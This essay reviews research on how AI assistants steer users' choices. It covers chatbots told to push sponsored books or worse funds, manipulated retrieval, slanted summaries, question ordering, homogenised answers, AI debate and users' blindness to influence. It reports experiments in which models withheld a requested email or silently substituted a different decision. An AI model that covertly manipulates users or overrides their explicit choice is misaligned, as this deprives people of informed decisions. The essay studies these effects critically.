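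In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular ebook readers each choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495. A random fifth of the books on display were sponsored, so readers unaffected by the promotion would choose a sponsored one about 20% of the time. When an ordinary search page put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of readers chose one. The share was 26.8% with a chatbot that placed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, which was not significantly different from the search page. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade readers to choose sponsored books, the share rose to 61.2%. Warning readers and labelling the books "Sponsored" lowered it to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance.

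The chatbot could steer people toward the sponsored books without hiding the others. It often added caveats to the unsponsored books or described them flatly, and it wrote an average of 67 more words about the sponsored ones. The caveats and flat descriptions predicted people's choices better than any kind of praise did, though the researchers didn't vary the techniques separately. An option can therefore be on the list and still get little consideration. Only 22.3% of the people who talked to the persuading chatbot reported any bias, so the woman with the job offer might not notice if "decline" had a dull paragraph.

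The chatbot also showed people fewer books by default. A search on the ordinary page brought up 50 books over five pages, while each chatbot search returned five, though people could ask for more. The shorter list didn't obviously hurt them. At the end they could swap their book for $1, and 30–39% kept it, with no reliable difference between the search page and any version of the chatbot. People who used a chatbot were more satisfied with the experience, though no more confident that the book suited them. But the swap only tests whether a book was worth more than a dollar to its reader, not whether the reader would have preferred one of the 45 books the chatbot didn't show.

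It is also hard to say that anyone chose the wrong novel. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) offered people two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of good choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund cut it by almost 30. It was just as influential when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest. Human advisers with an incentive to promote a fund also swayed people, but significantly less.

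In the workshop paper *The Illusion of Choice*, Choi, Ali and colleagues (2026) studied manipulation in retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents and writes its answer from them. They planted corrupted sources and told the model to reframe what it fetched. The decisions they tested were artificial and had a known right answer. Compared with a neutral version, the manipulation cut accuracy by up to 50 percentage points among people and up to 28 among AI agents deciding on someone's behalf.

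In all four experiments, someone told the model to pursue a particular outcome. The experiments show that steering can work and can leave users worse off, but they don't show that assistants steer users without such instructions.

### Ordinary assistants in a clothes shop

In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal (2025) gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. One group used standard online search, one used ordinary ChatGPT, one used ordinary Gemini, and one used a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer people towards more expensive products. All three groups with an assistant spent more than the search group, but the items people bought had similar Amazon ratings in every group. The increase in spending was largest with the customised version of ChatGPT, at over €1 on average.

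In an article for ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Zac and Gal attribute the extra spending to two changes. First, shoppers see different products. Amazon's search tends to favour best sellers, while the assistants drew attention to established brands, which often cost more. In Zac and Gal's large-scale simulations, a few such brands dominated the top recommendations. Second, the assistant describes products differently. The customised version used slightly warmer language and told one shopper looking for a black T-shirt that a better one might save money in the long run.

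The results for ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini are the best evidence here that assistants can change the options users see without anyone asking them to. The shift towards famous brands looks more like sameness than sycophancy, since it doesn't depend on what the shopper was leaning towards. However, a list of best sellers is no more neutral than a list of brands, and user ratings are a rough measure of quality. Some shoppers may also have been glad to pay a little more for a name they knew. Finding out would have required showing them the cheaper shirts the assistant left out.

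Shoppers may still see a product elsewhere if the assistant leaves it off its list. *From Clicks to Conversations*, from the German market-research institute NIM, describes an experiment in which shoppers with an assistant kept browsing, filtering and comparing products in the ordinary shop, and used the assistant as an extra tool. The woman with the job offer has no such page to check for options the assistant left out.

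### When the summary changes the product

An assistant can also include an option but change what people learn about it. According to *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, a UC San Diego news release, researchers had six language models summarise reviews and found that the summaries changed the sentiment in 26.5% of cases. The researchers then asked 70 people whether they would buy products such as headsets and radios. People who read a summary said yes 84% of the time, compared with 52% for people who read the original review. That is a difference of 32 percentage points, or about 62% in relative terms, though the release calls it 32% more likely.

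That 32-point difference doesn't apply to summaries in general, because the researchers picked examples where the framing had changed dramatically. If only the 26.5% of summaries with changed sentiment affected buying, and each raised it by 32 points, the average effect would be about 8 points. Even that would be too high if, as seems likely, most changes are milder than the chosen examples. The models were also small or old by current standards, and only GPT-3.5-turbo was closed.

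No sponsor paid for these summaries, and the readers had expressed no preference for the models to cater to. As a side effect of shortening the text, the summaries tended to drop nuances from further down the review, which could mislead every reader in the same direction. The researchers tried 18 ways of reducing the models' errors, and none worked in all cases.

### How a question can rule things out

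An assistant that asks questions first can remove options before it recommends anything. *Controlling the Conversation* (Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how this could happen. In the model, each question divides the remaining options into groups. The user doesn't know the individual options, but she can sense the average value of each group, and she picks the group with the highest average. The assistant then divides that group and repeats the process until one option is left.

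An invented example shows why the order of questions matters. A user is looking for a restaurant, and the numbers measure how much she would enjoy each of four restaurants if she knew them.

| | Elegant | Informal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Meat | 4 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Average | 6.5 | 4 | 5.25 |

If the assistant first asks "meat or fish?", she chooses meat, because the meat options average 5.5 and the fish options average 5. She then chooses informal and ends up with a 7. If it first asks "elegant or informal?", she chooses elegant, then fish, and ends up with a 9. Both questions are sensible, and she answers honestly each time. On the first path she has no reason for regret, because she got a 7 after turning down a group that averaged 5, and she never learns that the group contained a 9.

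An assistant can't steer her to the two restaurants worth 1 and 4 in this way. The group she picks always has an average at least as high as the set it came from, so her final restaurant must be worth at least the overall average of 5.25.

The assistant also has to guess at her tastes. Banchio and his colleagues show that its best strategy is to recommend one option at a time, in a partly random order, and ask whether she wants that or something else. In an article for Bocconi University, Banchio gives the example of a waiter who always starts with the most expensive dish, which some customers will ignore. With n options, the best random strategy guarantees the company behind the assistant at least 1/(n − 1) of what it could have earned by knowing her tastes, or a ninth with ten restaurants. That is the worst case, and an assistant with a record of her past choices might do much better.

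The result depends on people judging a group by its average. If the user judged each group by its best restaurant, she would reach the 9 whichever question came first. She could also name a restaurant herself, which the model doesn't allow. The averaging assumption seems most realistic when she knows little about what a group contains. Suppose an assistant asks the woman, "Would you rather take the new job or stay where you are?" Staying may sound like a poor option because she is thinking of staying on her present terms. If she says she would rather go, the conversation moves on, and renegotiating those terms never comes up.

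Banchio and his colleagues model a company with its own interests, but in the restaurant example, an assistant with no such interests would have the same effect if it happened to ask about meat and fish first.

### When the user changes her mind

Earlier messages can also limit what an assistant will do later. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) describes relational schema lock-in, in which an assistant's picture of the user from earlier exchanges overrides what she is asking for now. He describes it as a counterpoint to sycophancy.

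In one test, six models each spent ten turns helping a simulated founder think through taking a company public. The founder then decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 replies contained an email announcing that decision. The model withheld the email in 45 replies, and in the other 36 it wrote one that announced something else, such as a pause or a plan to go public later.

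In another test, a simulated executive discussed whether to rehire a colleague, then asked for a letter or announcement that went against the position built up in the conversation. The models supplied it in 197 of 270 cases, but 71 of those texts contained changes that nobody had requested. Five of the models also got the same requests without the earlier conversation, and they supplied the text all 130 times. So the earlier conversation affected the results, and the models weren't simply being cautious about the decision. Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied the text in 4 of 45 cases, while GPT-5.5 did so every time. But GPT-5.4, a closely related model, substituted a different decision in 13 of its 15 emails about going public.

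Yang then tested what people do when an assistant writes a different letter from the one they requested. He had 360 participants manage an imaginary investment, use an assistant to write a letter supporting it, and later ask for a letter cancelling it. For 60 of them, the assistant instead wrote a letter suspending the investment, and 45 (75%) sent it. Eleven of those 45 said at the end that they had meant to cancel. The others may have missed the change, or read the letter and decided that suspending was better. Yang wrote the assistant's replies in advance, so the experiment can't show how often real assistants make such substitutions.

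An assistant may be right to question a sudden reversal. A friend who had spent the evening listening to the woman argue for accepting the job would probably ask what had changed. But if she asked for a letter declining the job and the assistant wrote one requesting more time, it would have replaced an option she had explicitly chosen. As with writing assistants that shift people's opinions, the user may approve the text without having chosen the position it takes.

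### The same ideas for everyone

Ghosh and colleagues worry that models share the same blind spots, partly because of the findings in *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). Jiang and colleagues took 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, such as writing a motto, and had each model answer every request 50 times. They compared the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, on a scale where 1 is identical. Within a single model, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

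*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) questions whether these numbers show as much as they seem to. Answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will look similar even when their ideas differ. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas, 20–32% of pairs still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored that high two to three times as often, so topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. But nobody gave the same requests to a matched group of people, whose answers might also be similar.

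The finding that models share just two metaphors for time, a river and a weaver, also needs correcting. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers from 15 models and found a river in 80.5%, a weaver in 13.6%, and many rarer comparisons. Of the answers Jiang and colleagues had gathered from 43 other models, 90.2% used a river and 3.3% used weaving. Models converge mainly on the river, but answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

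The rarer ideas came largely from the 132 of 750 replies that offered several metaphors at once. The models compared time to 37 different things, and 26 of them appeared only in those replies. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. So a model can produce at least some of the options it leaves out by default, and users may get them by asking for more.

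Even strong evidence that assistants give similar replies wouldn't show that users miss options they want. If every assistant gave everyone with a job offer the same complete list of six options, the replies would be nearly identical, but nobody would lose an option. To measure loss, researchers need to collect a separate pool of reasonable options and calculate the share that the assistant mentions, known here as option coverage. The omitted options also have to matter to users. Few people who asked for a metaphor and got one about a river would mind missing one about a pickpocket.

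### Would people have switched?

| Study | What it isolates | Did options go missing? |
|---|---|---|
| Werner and colleagues | A seller's interest | No, both novels stayed on offer |
| Salvi and colleagues | A sponsor's interest | Yes, but the main test was how the chatbot presented books |
| Greubel and colleagues | The interest of whoever promotes a fund | No, people chose between both funds |
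| *The Illusion of Choice* | A manipulator's interest | Not tested, since the evidence was what changed |
| Zac and Gal | A seller's interest in one group, possibly sameness in two | Best sellers gave way to brands |
| UC San Diego | A side effect of summarising | Details did, products didn't |
| Banchio and colleagues | A company's interest, in theory | Yes, with every question |
| Yang | The user's earlier direction | Yes, sometimes the one she had asked for |
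| Jiang and colleagues | Sameness | Unknown without a full list of possible answers |

None of these studies isolates the effect of sycophancy. The closest evidence is still Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that a chatbot raised more arguments for the side a person favoured, but those arguments were about two fixed choices. The same tendency plausibly shapes which options an assistant lists, though these experiments don't measure that.

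None of these studies showed people the options an assistant had left out and counted how many switched. Salvi and colleagues came closest. They told readers which books were sponsored, then let them choose again between their book and $1. Among readers whose chatbot had tried to persuade them, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points from about a third, a drop of roughly one in seven. But readers couldn't exchange the book for another one. Some may have taken the money simply because they resented the deception, since the share also fell by 3.2 points among people whose chatbot had described every book neutrally, few of whom had chosen a sponsored book.

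In *The Illusion of Choice*, about 40% of people corrected their first decision after getting new evidence, compared with 93% of the AI agents. People may have become attached to a decision that felt like their own, or they may have distrusted the new evidence after being misled. Only 60% of the manipulated group recognised the manipulation even after the researchers disclosed it. Correcting a mistake about the evidence is also different from discovering an option one had never considered.

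*Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) offers part of a better design, though it studied recommendation algorithms rather than chatbots. It measured people's preferences before they chose with an algorithm's help, which in principle lets a researcher work out how much worse off a poor menu leaves each person. A study of assistants could ask people what they want from a job, let them consult an assistant and decide, then show them the options it had left out. Some people would switch only because a researcher had drawn their attention to an option, so a second group should instead be reminded of options the assistant had already mentioned. The difference in switching between the two groups would be a fair estimate of how many people had missed something they wanted.

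## Does simulated debate open up a question or close it?

Users can look for what an assistant left out themselves by asking it to argue the other side. In a simulated debate, the assistant argues different sides of a question, either in a single reply or through several AI personas, and the user judges. If the woman with the job offer had asked for the best case against accepting, she would almost certainly have read about declining. But a debate can also stay within the options the assistant had already picked. A missing option is then harder to notice than in a list, because people expect opponents to bring up anything that matters.

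### How a debate stays within limits

The simplest form is a reply that gives points for and against in one voice and then sums up. Suppose it compares accepting and declining fairly, and finds that accepting is better for the woman's career and declining is better for her security. The verdict then depends on which of these matters more. If the assistant writes "Since growth is important to you, accepting looks like the stronger choice", it may have inferred that priority from her opening message, where she only said that she was leaning towards yes. If so, the summary presents her own leaning as the result of the comparison, even though the arguments were fair.

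Users can also ask an assistant to argue against the option they favour. The assistant then chooses which objections to raise. It could tell the woman that change is stressful and that her commute would be ten minutes longer. It could instead point out that her present manager has promoted her twice, and that she knows nobody at the new company who would do the same. If it raises only the first two objections, she can dismiss them in seconds and feel that her decision has survived a test. She can't tell from one reply that a stronger case existed, though audits of even-handedness can look for a pattern across many replies.

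In the most elaborate form, several personas argue. The woman might ask for two career coaches, one bold and one cautious, to debate how she should handle the offer. The bold coach wants her to start in two weeks, while the new team is still forming. The cautious coach wants her to wait two months to hand over her projects, collect her annual bonus and take a holiday. They answer each other's points, and she decides that the cautious coach is right. The debate may well have given her a better start date, but neither coach questioned whether she should take the job.

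Personas can easily share a premise because they usually share a prompt and a model. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) found that the accuracy of models' answers varied strongly with the stance built into a question, and warns that models can reinforce false presuppositions. Two coaches who both start from "she is leaning towards taking it" share that slant, and giving them different personalities may not help much. *Bias in the Mirror* (2024), which sets copies of one model against each other, cites work by Taubenfeld and colleagues in which models' biases persisted through simulated political debates.

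### What an answered objection does to a belief

Psychologists studied this kind of argument long before chatbots. They compared one-sided messages, which ignore the opposing case, with two-sided messages, which discuss it. The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe pooled the experiments in 1999, and *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) summarises his results. In 42 studies, messages that raised opposing arguments and refuted them were slightly more persuasive than one-sided messages (correlation 0.08). In 65 studies, messages that mentioned opposing arguments without refuting them were slightly less persuasive than one-sided messages (correlation −0.05). In *Testing a model of message sidedness* (1990), Allen, Hale and colleagues found the same ranking of the three message types across 17 messages.

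These effects are small. A correlation of 0.08 is roughly the difference between persuading 54% of people and persuading 46%. When O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, combined all 107 comparisons, the two effects cancelled out, leaving an average correlation of −0.002. They also estimated that a new study's correlation could plausibly fall anywhere from −0.28 to 0.27, so nobody could predict from these averages how a particular reply would affect a particular person.

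Still, the direction is relevant to debates. "You may miss your colleagues, but you can easily stay in touch" raises an objection to the new job and answers it. This reply would look balanced, but it could push the woman slightly further towards accepting than one that never mentioned her colleagues. A list of unanswered drawbacks would also look balanced, but it should, if anything, weaken her leaning a little.

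Seeing objections answered may also affect how she reacts to later arguments. According to inoculation theory, meeting weakened counterarguments prepares people to resist stronger ones. *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961) tested this on 168 students, using health beliefs that almost everyone accepted, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Some students read a text that raised two objections to a belief and refuted them. Then they read a strong attack on the belief, which used either the same objections or new ones.

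| What students read | Average belief on a 15-point scale |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the belief | 12.44 |
| An attack only | 9.94 |
| Refuted objections, then an attack using the same ones | 12.16 |
| Refuted objections, then an attack using new ones | 9.96 |
| Refuted objections and supporting arguments, then an attack using new objections | 11.25 |

The refuted objections protected the belief almost completely when the attack repeated them, but not at all when the attack was new. Adding supporting arguments gave some protection against new attacks. In this experiment, refuted objections alone made the belief harder to shift later but didn't strengthen it, although people often describe inoculation as strengthening a belief. However, the students already agreed so strongly that their scores had little room to rise.

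Other research supports broader effects. An abstract by Papageorgis and McGuire from the same year, quoted in Real Good Center's *Inoculation and Prebunking*, reports both "a direct strengthening effect" and protection against other arguments. A 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, cited in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), also found that protection extends to arguments the inoculation didn't cover. The evidence is therefore more consistent for greater resistance than for a stronger belief.

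If this applies to assistants, a debate in which the case for staying loses could make the woman feel that she has already dealt with that case when a friend makes it over dinner. Debates between personas usually contain supporting arguments as well as refutations, like McGuire's combined texts, so the debate might also make her more resistant to arguments she hasn't heard, such as that she could renegotiate her present job. But McGuire's results may not carry over to her decision, because he deliberately chose beliefs that his students had rarely heard anyone attack, and most people have heard plenty of reasons not to change jobs.

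It isn't clear that anyone has tested two-sided messages or inoculation with an AI debate. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* applies inoculation theory in the opposite direction, proposing that people learn to resist AI's failures by experiencing some of them first-hand. The idea that a staged debate inoculates users against better advice is a reasonable guess based on older research.

### Experiments in which debate helped

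Most tests of AI debate have come from researchers looking for ways to supervise AI systems that know more than people do. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a person decides between them. The researchers hope that each debater will expose the other's errors, making a false answer harder to defend than a true one.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Before and after three rounds of discussion with GPT-4o, participants judged whether claims about the disease were true. In debate sessions, two copies of the model argued for opposite answers and the participant could question either. In the other sessions, a single copy argued for one answer, which was right half the time.

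Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the single adviser. Debate had a clear advantage for people with mainstream views. Sceptical people improved in both kinds of session, and the difference between the two could be due to chance.

Debate helped people with mainstream views mainly by making them less likely to abandon a right answer. They switched from a wrong answer to a right one in about 15% of sessions, whether they heard a debate or a single adviser. But they switched from right to wrong in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser, compared with 8.6% of debates.

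The single adviser sometimes happened to argue for what the person already believed, as a sycophantic assistant would. When that belief was wrong, people kept it 81% of the time. When the adviser instead argued against a correct belief, about half of the people gave up that belief, and accuracy across all sessions with an opposing adviser fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. Someone who asks for a devil's advocate knows it is arguing against her on request, so she may be harder to mislead, but she would probably still be better off if another persona could answer its arguments.

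Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar benefit with a newer model and less familiar subjects. Participants chose between two statements about a scientific or technological development, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who talked to a single adviser instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The debate group started lower and so had more room to improve, but it also finished higher.

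Carro and colleagues also asked people about a related question that the debate hadn't covered, and accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as the benefit carrying over, but the increase was far from statistically significant. So although there is good evidence that a debate improved judgements on the question debated, there is little evidence that it improved thinking about related questions.

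In both experiments, the researchers chose the question, supplied the two possible answers and knew which was correct. They told each debater to argue for a different answer. Carro and colleagues also required each debater to keep to a consistent line of argument, because they worried that models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards a shared position and express the same content in different words. They recorded what participants believed beforehand but didn't tell the debaters.

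An ordinary assistant that stages a debate has none of these safeguards. It decides what the debate is about, writes both sides, and has usually just read which side the user prefers. The two career coaches could disagree in every line, yet neither would have a reason to show that the other's assumptions were wrong.

Debate also seems to help less when the debaters know no more than the judge. In earlier experiments that Carro and colleagues review, debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Without that advantage, it didn't consistently beat judges answering alone. An assistant may know more than the woman about typical salaries, but she knows more about her colleagues, her savings and how bored she is. A debate about her job could therefore help less than one about a virus.

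The effect of debate also depends on who judges it. When Carro and colleagues used AI models as judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that fall could be due to chance. This is a reason for caution about assistants that debate a question internally and show the user only the verdict, whereas the people in these experiments read both sides and decided for themselves.

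### Devil's advocates and panels

The most impressive result involving an AI devil's advocate comes from *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), in which 138 groups of three people had to choose the best candidate for a job. Everyone received some of the same information, but each member also had facts the others lacked, so the groups had to pool what they knew. In some groups, a chatbot that didn't know which candidate was best summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and played devil's advocate. With the chatbot, 56.5% of groups agreed on the right candidate, compared with 32.6% without it.

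The chatbot did all three things in the same conversations, so the experiment can't show how much the devil's advocacy contributed. Summarising alone might have revealed that one member knew something important. But the result suggests that an assistant can widen a discussion by getting people to share what they know, even when it doesn't know what is missing. It could ask the woman what her partner thinks, or whether her current employer has ever matched an outside offer.

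A devil's advocate can also make it easier to disagree. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member of a group felt less isolated when a chatbot raised objections: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." But the effect on the groups' decisions was subtle, and another junior member doubted that the extra mental effort was worthwhile if the outcome would be the same.

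*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports a clearer effect on opinions, which shifted more after people talked to a chatbot that opposed them than after they talked to either of two other kinds. But people can change their opinion without considering more options. The woman might switch from accepting to declining and still never think of renegotiating.

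*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports an experiment in which people made more accurate decisions with three AI advisers than with one, but five gave no further benefit. When the advisers all agreed, people felt strong pressure to conform and relied on them too much. A dissenting minority reduced that pressure, but a sharply divided panel left people confused, less accurate and less confident. Presenting the advisers in a human-like form made people feel more autonomous without improving their accuracy on average. Named personas with faces could therefore make the woman feel more independent without changing her options.

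*Supporting Perspective Acquisition and Opinion Formation on Societal Issues* (2026) is the study that comes closest to measuring whether debate broadens people's thinking. Participants listed the opinions and points of discussion they could think of on a social issue, then watched AI-generated debates in the style of Japanese rap battles. Together they listed 254 points beforehand and 247 new ones afterwards, nearly doubling the total. Among those who started with very little understanding of the issue, the total more than tripled.

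Counting the points people can list before and after a debate measures what they gained more directly than accuracy does. But the count doesn't show that the debate format was responsible, since people might have learned as many points from a good article. The new points also came from the debates, so counting them doesn't show what the debates left out. Viewers of the two career coaches, for example, could list many new considerations about start dates and still not notice what the coaches omitted.

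### How people respond to several perspectives

Most people who ask for advice don't request a debate, so the assistant's usual manner may matter more. In a three-week study of 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues also tested their sycophantic and challenging assistants, along with the neutral one that presents several perspectives. Some participants used no AI, and the rest each had 12 conversations with one of the assistants about personal matters such as relationships, habits and careers.

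People who talked to the sycophantic assistant felt better understood, found the conversations more helpful and intended more strongly to act on the advice than people in the other two groups. This fits the earlier finding that just over half of people chose the sycophantic style after trying all three. In that experiment, people were about equally likely to cite useful advice as their reason, whichever style they chose.

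The sycophantic assistant left people more certain of their views than the challenging one did, but not significantly more certain than the neutral one. The sycophantic and neutral groups also did not differ in intellectual humility, which includes willingness to accept that one might be wrong. So if the neutral assistant broadened people's thinking, it did so without measurably making them less certain or more humble. Direct challenge seems to make people doubt their views more than an impartial overview does.

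The way Ibrahim and colleagues built the neutral assistant may partly explain this. They had the model write a reply without telling it what stance to take, then removed language that validated or affirmed the user in a second step. That is a sensible way to isolate the effect of affirmation, their aim, but it doesn't add any options. They didn't count the options people considered, so their results can't show whether a neutral or challenging assistant left people with more to choose from.

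### When debate widens the consideration set

The best evidence that debate helps comes from cases where the debaters really oppose each other. People judged factual claims more accurately when two debaters had to defend incompatible answers, and a single adviser gave no such overall benefit. In experiments on dissent within a panel, a minority view helped, but a sharp split did harm. These results concern accuracy and reliance on advice. Opposition could plausibly also keep the woman considering options such as declining, but nobody seems to have measured that.

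Hiding the user's leaning from the debaters is a sensible but untested precaution. Carro and colleagues hid it in every debate, so they couldn't measure how much this helped. Users can do something similar by starting a new conversation and describing the decision without saying what they want, although stored information about them may still reveal their preference.

The wording of the question probably matters most, though the evidence for this is mainly logical. A debate about when to start can't conclude that the user should decline the offer unless one of the debaters rejects the question. "What should I do about this offer?" leaves room for every option, but the assistant still has to think of them. One persona's job could be to challenge the question and ask what the others have assumed. It is unclear whether this would work, since a persona running on the same model may overlook the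 same things.

The woman could avoid that problem by asking friends what they would consider and adding their suggestions to the assistant's. A different persona could then make the best case for each option. With six options, the debate might be as confusing as a sharply divided panel, so she could start with a short paragraph on each and save the full debate for the two she finds hardest to choose between.

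## Do users know how far they were steered?

People who think they reached a conclusion unaided have no reason to ask friends for options the assistant may have left out. So it matters how well people judge an assistant's influence on them, which researchers can partly measure.

### Measuring the mistake

In a hypothetical experiment, researchers randomly divide people who face the same choice into two large groups. One group decides alone, and 30% choose X. The other consults an assistant first, and 45% choose X. Random division makes the groups alike, so about 30% of the group that consulted the assistant would have chosen X without it. The assistant therefore changed the choice of at least 15 in every 100 people it advised.

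The researchers then ask the advised group whether the advice changed their choice, and 4 in 100 say yes. Even if all four are right, at least 11 in 100 are mistaken.

The true number of mistaken people could be much higher, because an assistant can push people both ways. If it moved 25 in 100 towards X and 10 away from it, the groups would still differ by 15 points, but 35 choices would have changed and at least 31 people would be mistaken. Nobody can say which people these are, because each of them chose only once. The groups also have to be large to give a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the 15-point difference runs from about 2 to 28 points with 100 people in each group, and from about 11 to 19 with 1,000.

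Users who feel in control aren't necessarily mistaken. If the woman with the job offer reads a good argument for declining, thinks it over and changes her mind, she was both influenced and in control. She is mistaken only if she says she would have made the same choice without the assistant when she wouldn't have.

In Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment, 61.2% of readers chose a sponsored book when the chatbot was trying to persuade them, compared with 26.8% when it described every book neutrally. The persuasion therefore changed at least 34 choices in 100. Only about 22 readers in 100 reported any bias, so at least 12 in 100 were persuaded without reporting any. The same calculation gives no minimum for the experiment with the two Murakami novels. The assistant changed at least 36 choices in 100, but 61 people in 100 realised that it was steering them, so everyone it moved could have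 been among them.

### Why people misjudge their own reasons

Psychologists found mistakes of this kind long before chatbots. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right about four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain a choice by inferring a plausible reason for it, much as an onlooker would.

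In research on choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain their choice. Sometimes the researchers secretly handed over the other photograph instead. People missed most of these swaps and often gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. In Yang's experiment with letters, most people similarly sent a letter suspending an investment after asking for one that cancelled it.

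Magicians rely on a similar weakness when they "force" a card. In a 2015 study by Jay Olson and colleagues, a magician flipped through a deck and asked people to choose a card. Every other card was still in the deck, just as the woman could still have declined, but he influenced the choice 98% of the time and only 9% noticed. If people would otherwise have picked the target card about once in 52 tries, at least 87 in 100 were wrong about how freely they had chosen.

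Few people care which card they pick, though, and nobody had a reason to prefer one of four identical pairs of stockings. People probably know more about why they took a job. These experiments make it plausible that an assistant could steer people without their knowing, but they can't show how often it happens.

### Suggestions that set the direction

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early test with a language model. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the rest had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The assistant was built on GPT-3, now a very old model. Without telling the writers, the researchers had instructed it to argue to one group that social media is good and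 to the other that it is bad.

In a survey afterwards, 45% of the people whose assistant favoured social media said that it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant shifted opinions about as far the other way. The effect on the essays was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but about half of it remained among those who took four to six minutes, so haste explains only part of it.

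Few writers noticed the slant, although independent raters judged that 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested argued the intended side. Only 10% of people whose view the assistant supported said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those whose view it contradicted.

Jakesch and colleagues also conclude that people were often unaware of the assistant's influence, but the evidence for this is weaker. About 34% of the people it agreed with, and 20% of those it contradicted, said that it had inspired or changed their thinking and argument. By the calculation above, the favourable assistant changed at least 10 survey answers in 100. More people than that acknowledged some influence, so everyone whose answer changed could have been among them. The effect on the essays was larger, but the researchers measured it in sentences, so we can't tell from it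 how many writers were mistaken.

Participants' recollections of their earlier opinions are better evidence that they misjudged the influence. The researchers waited until the end of the study to ask about these opinions, because they worried that people who stated an opinion at the start would feel bound to it. Random assignment should have made the earlier opinions about the same in every group, but people's recollections differed by 0.14 standard deviations depending on the assistant they had used. Some writers apparently remembered an earlier opinion that was closer to what they had just written. A person whose memory shifts like this won't notice that she has changed her mind. The effect is small, and some people may only have wanted their answers to look consistent. The shift also blurs the comparison between writers the assistant supported and writers it contradicted, because the researchers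 used these recollections to tell them apart.

In *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues investigated how the influence works. They had 19 people write about social media with a similar slanted assistant, then played back each session and asked the writer what they had been thinking. They also analysed the logs of 1,291 writing sessions, but these came from the 2023 experiment, so they aren't independent evidence of the effect. The logs also come from different people than the interviews.

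The interviewees gave similar accounts of being interrupted by a suggestion while planning a sentence, then stopping to decide whether they agreed with it. Many accepted anything they could live with. One writer kept two generic sentences from the assistant because they "didn't contradict what I was going to say", then added a personal experience to explain them, so the writer's own example illustrated the assistant's point. Another had meant to concentrate on the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Rejecting a suggestion didn't always return writers to their own plans either. Two people disliked the assistant's suggestions so much that they argued against them, and so still wrote about the topics it had raised.

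The writers felt in control because they could reject or edit anything. One said the assistant hadn't influenced them, since they had turned down some of its suggestions. Bhat and colleagues reply that the writers could decide whether to accept each suggestion but not which ideas the assistant offered. Likewise, the woman with the job offer could choose among three ways of accepting it, but she didn't choose which options the assistant showed her.

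The researchers conclude that writers didn't notice the influence, but some of the interviews are more mixed. While watching the replay, one writer saw that they had moved away from a neutral stance and was fine with that. Another said they would probably have given a different reason without the assistant. By then, neither was mistaken about what had happened. The replay may have helped them see it, which makes it a promising tool, although the researchers used it only to prompt their memories.

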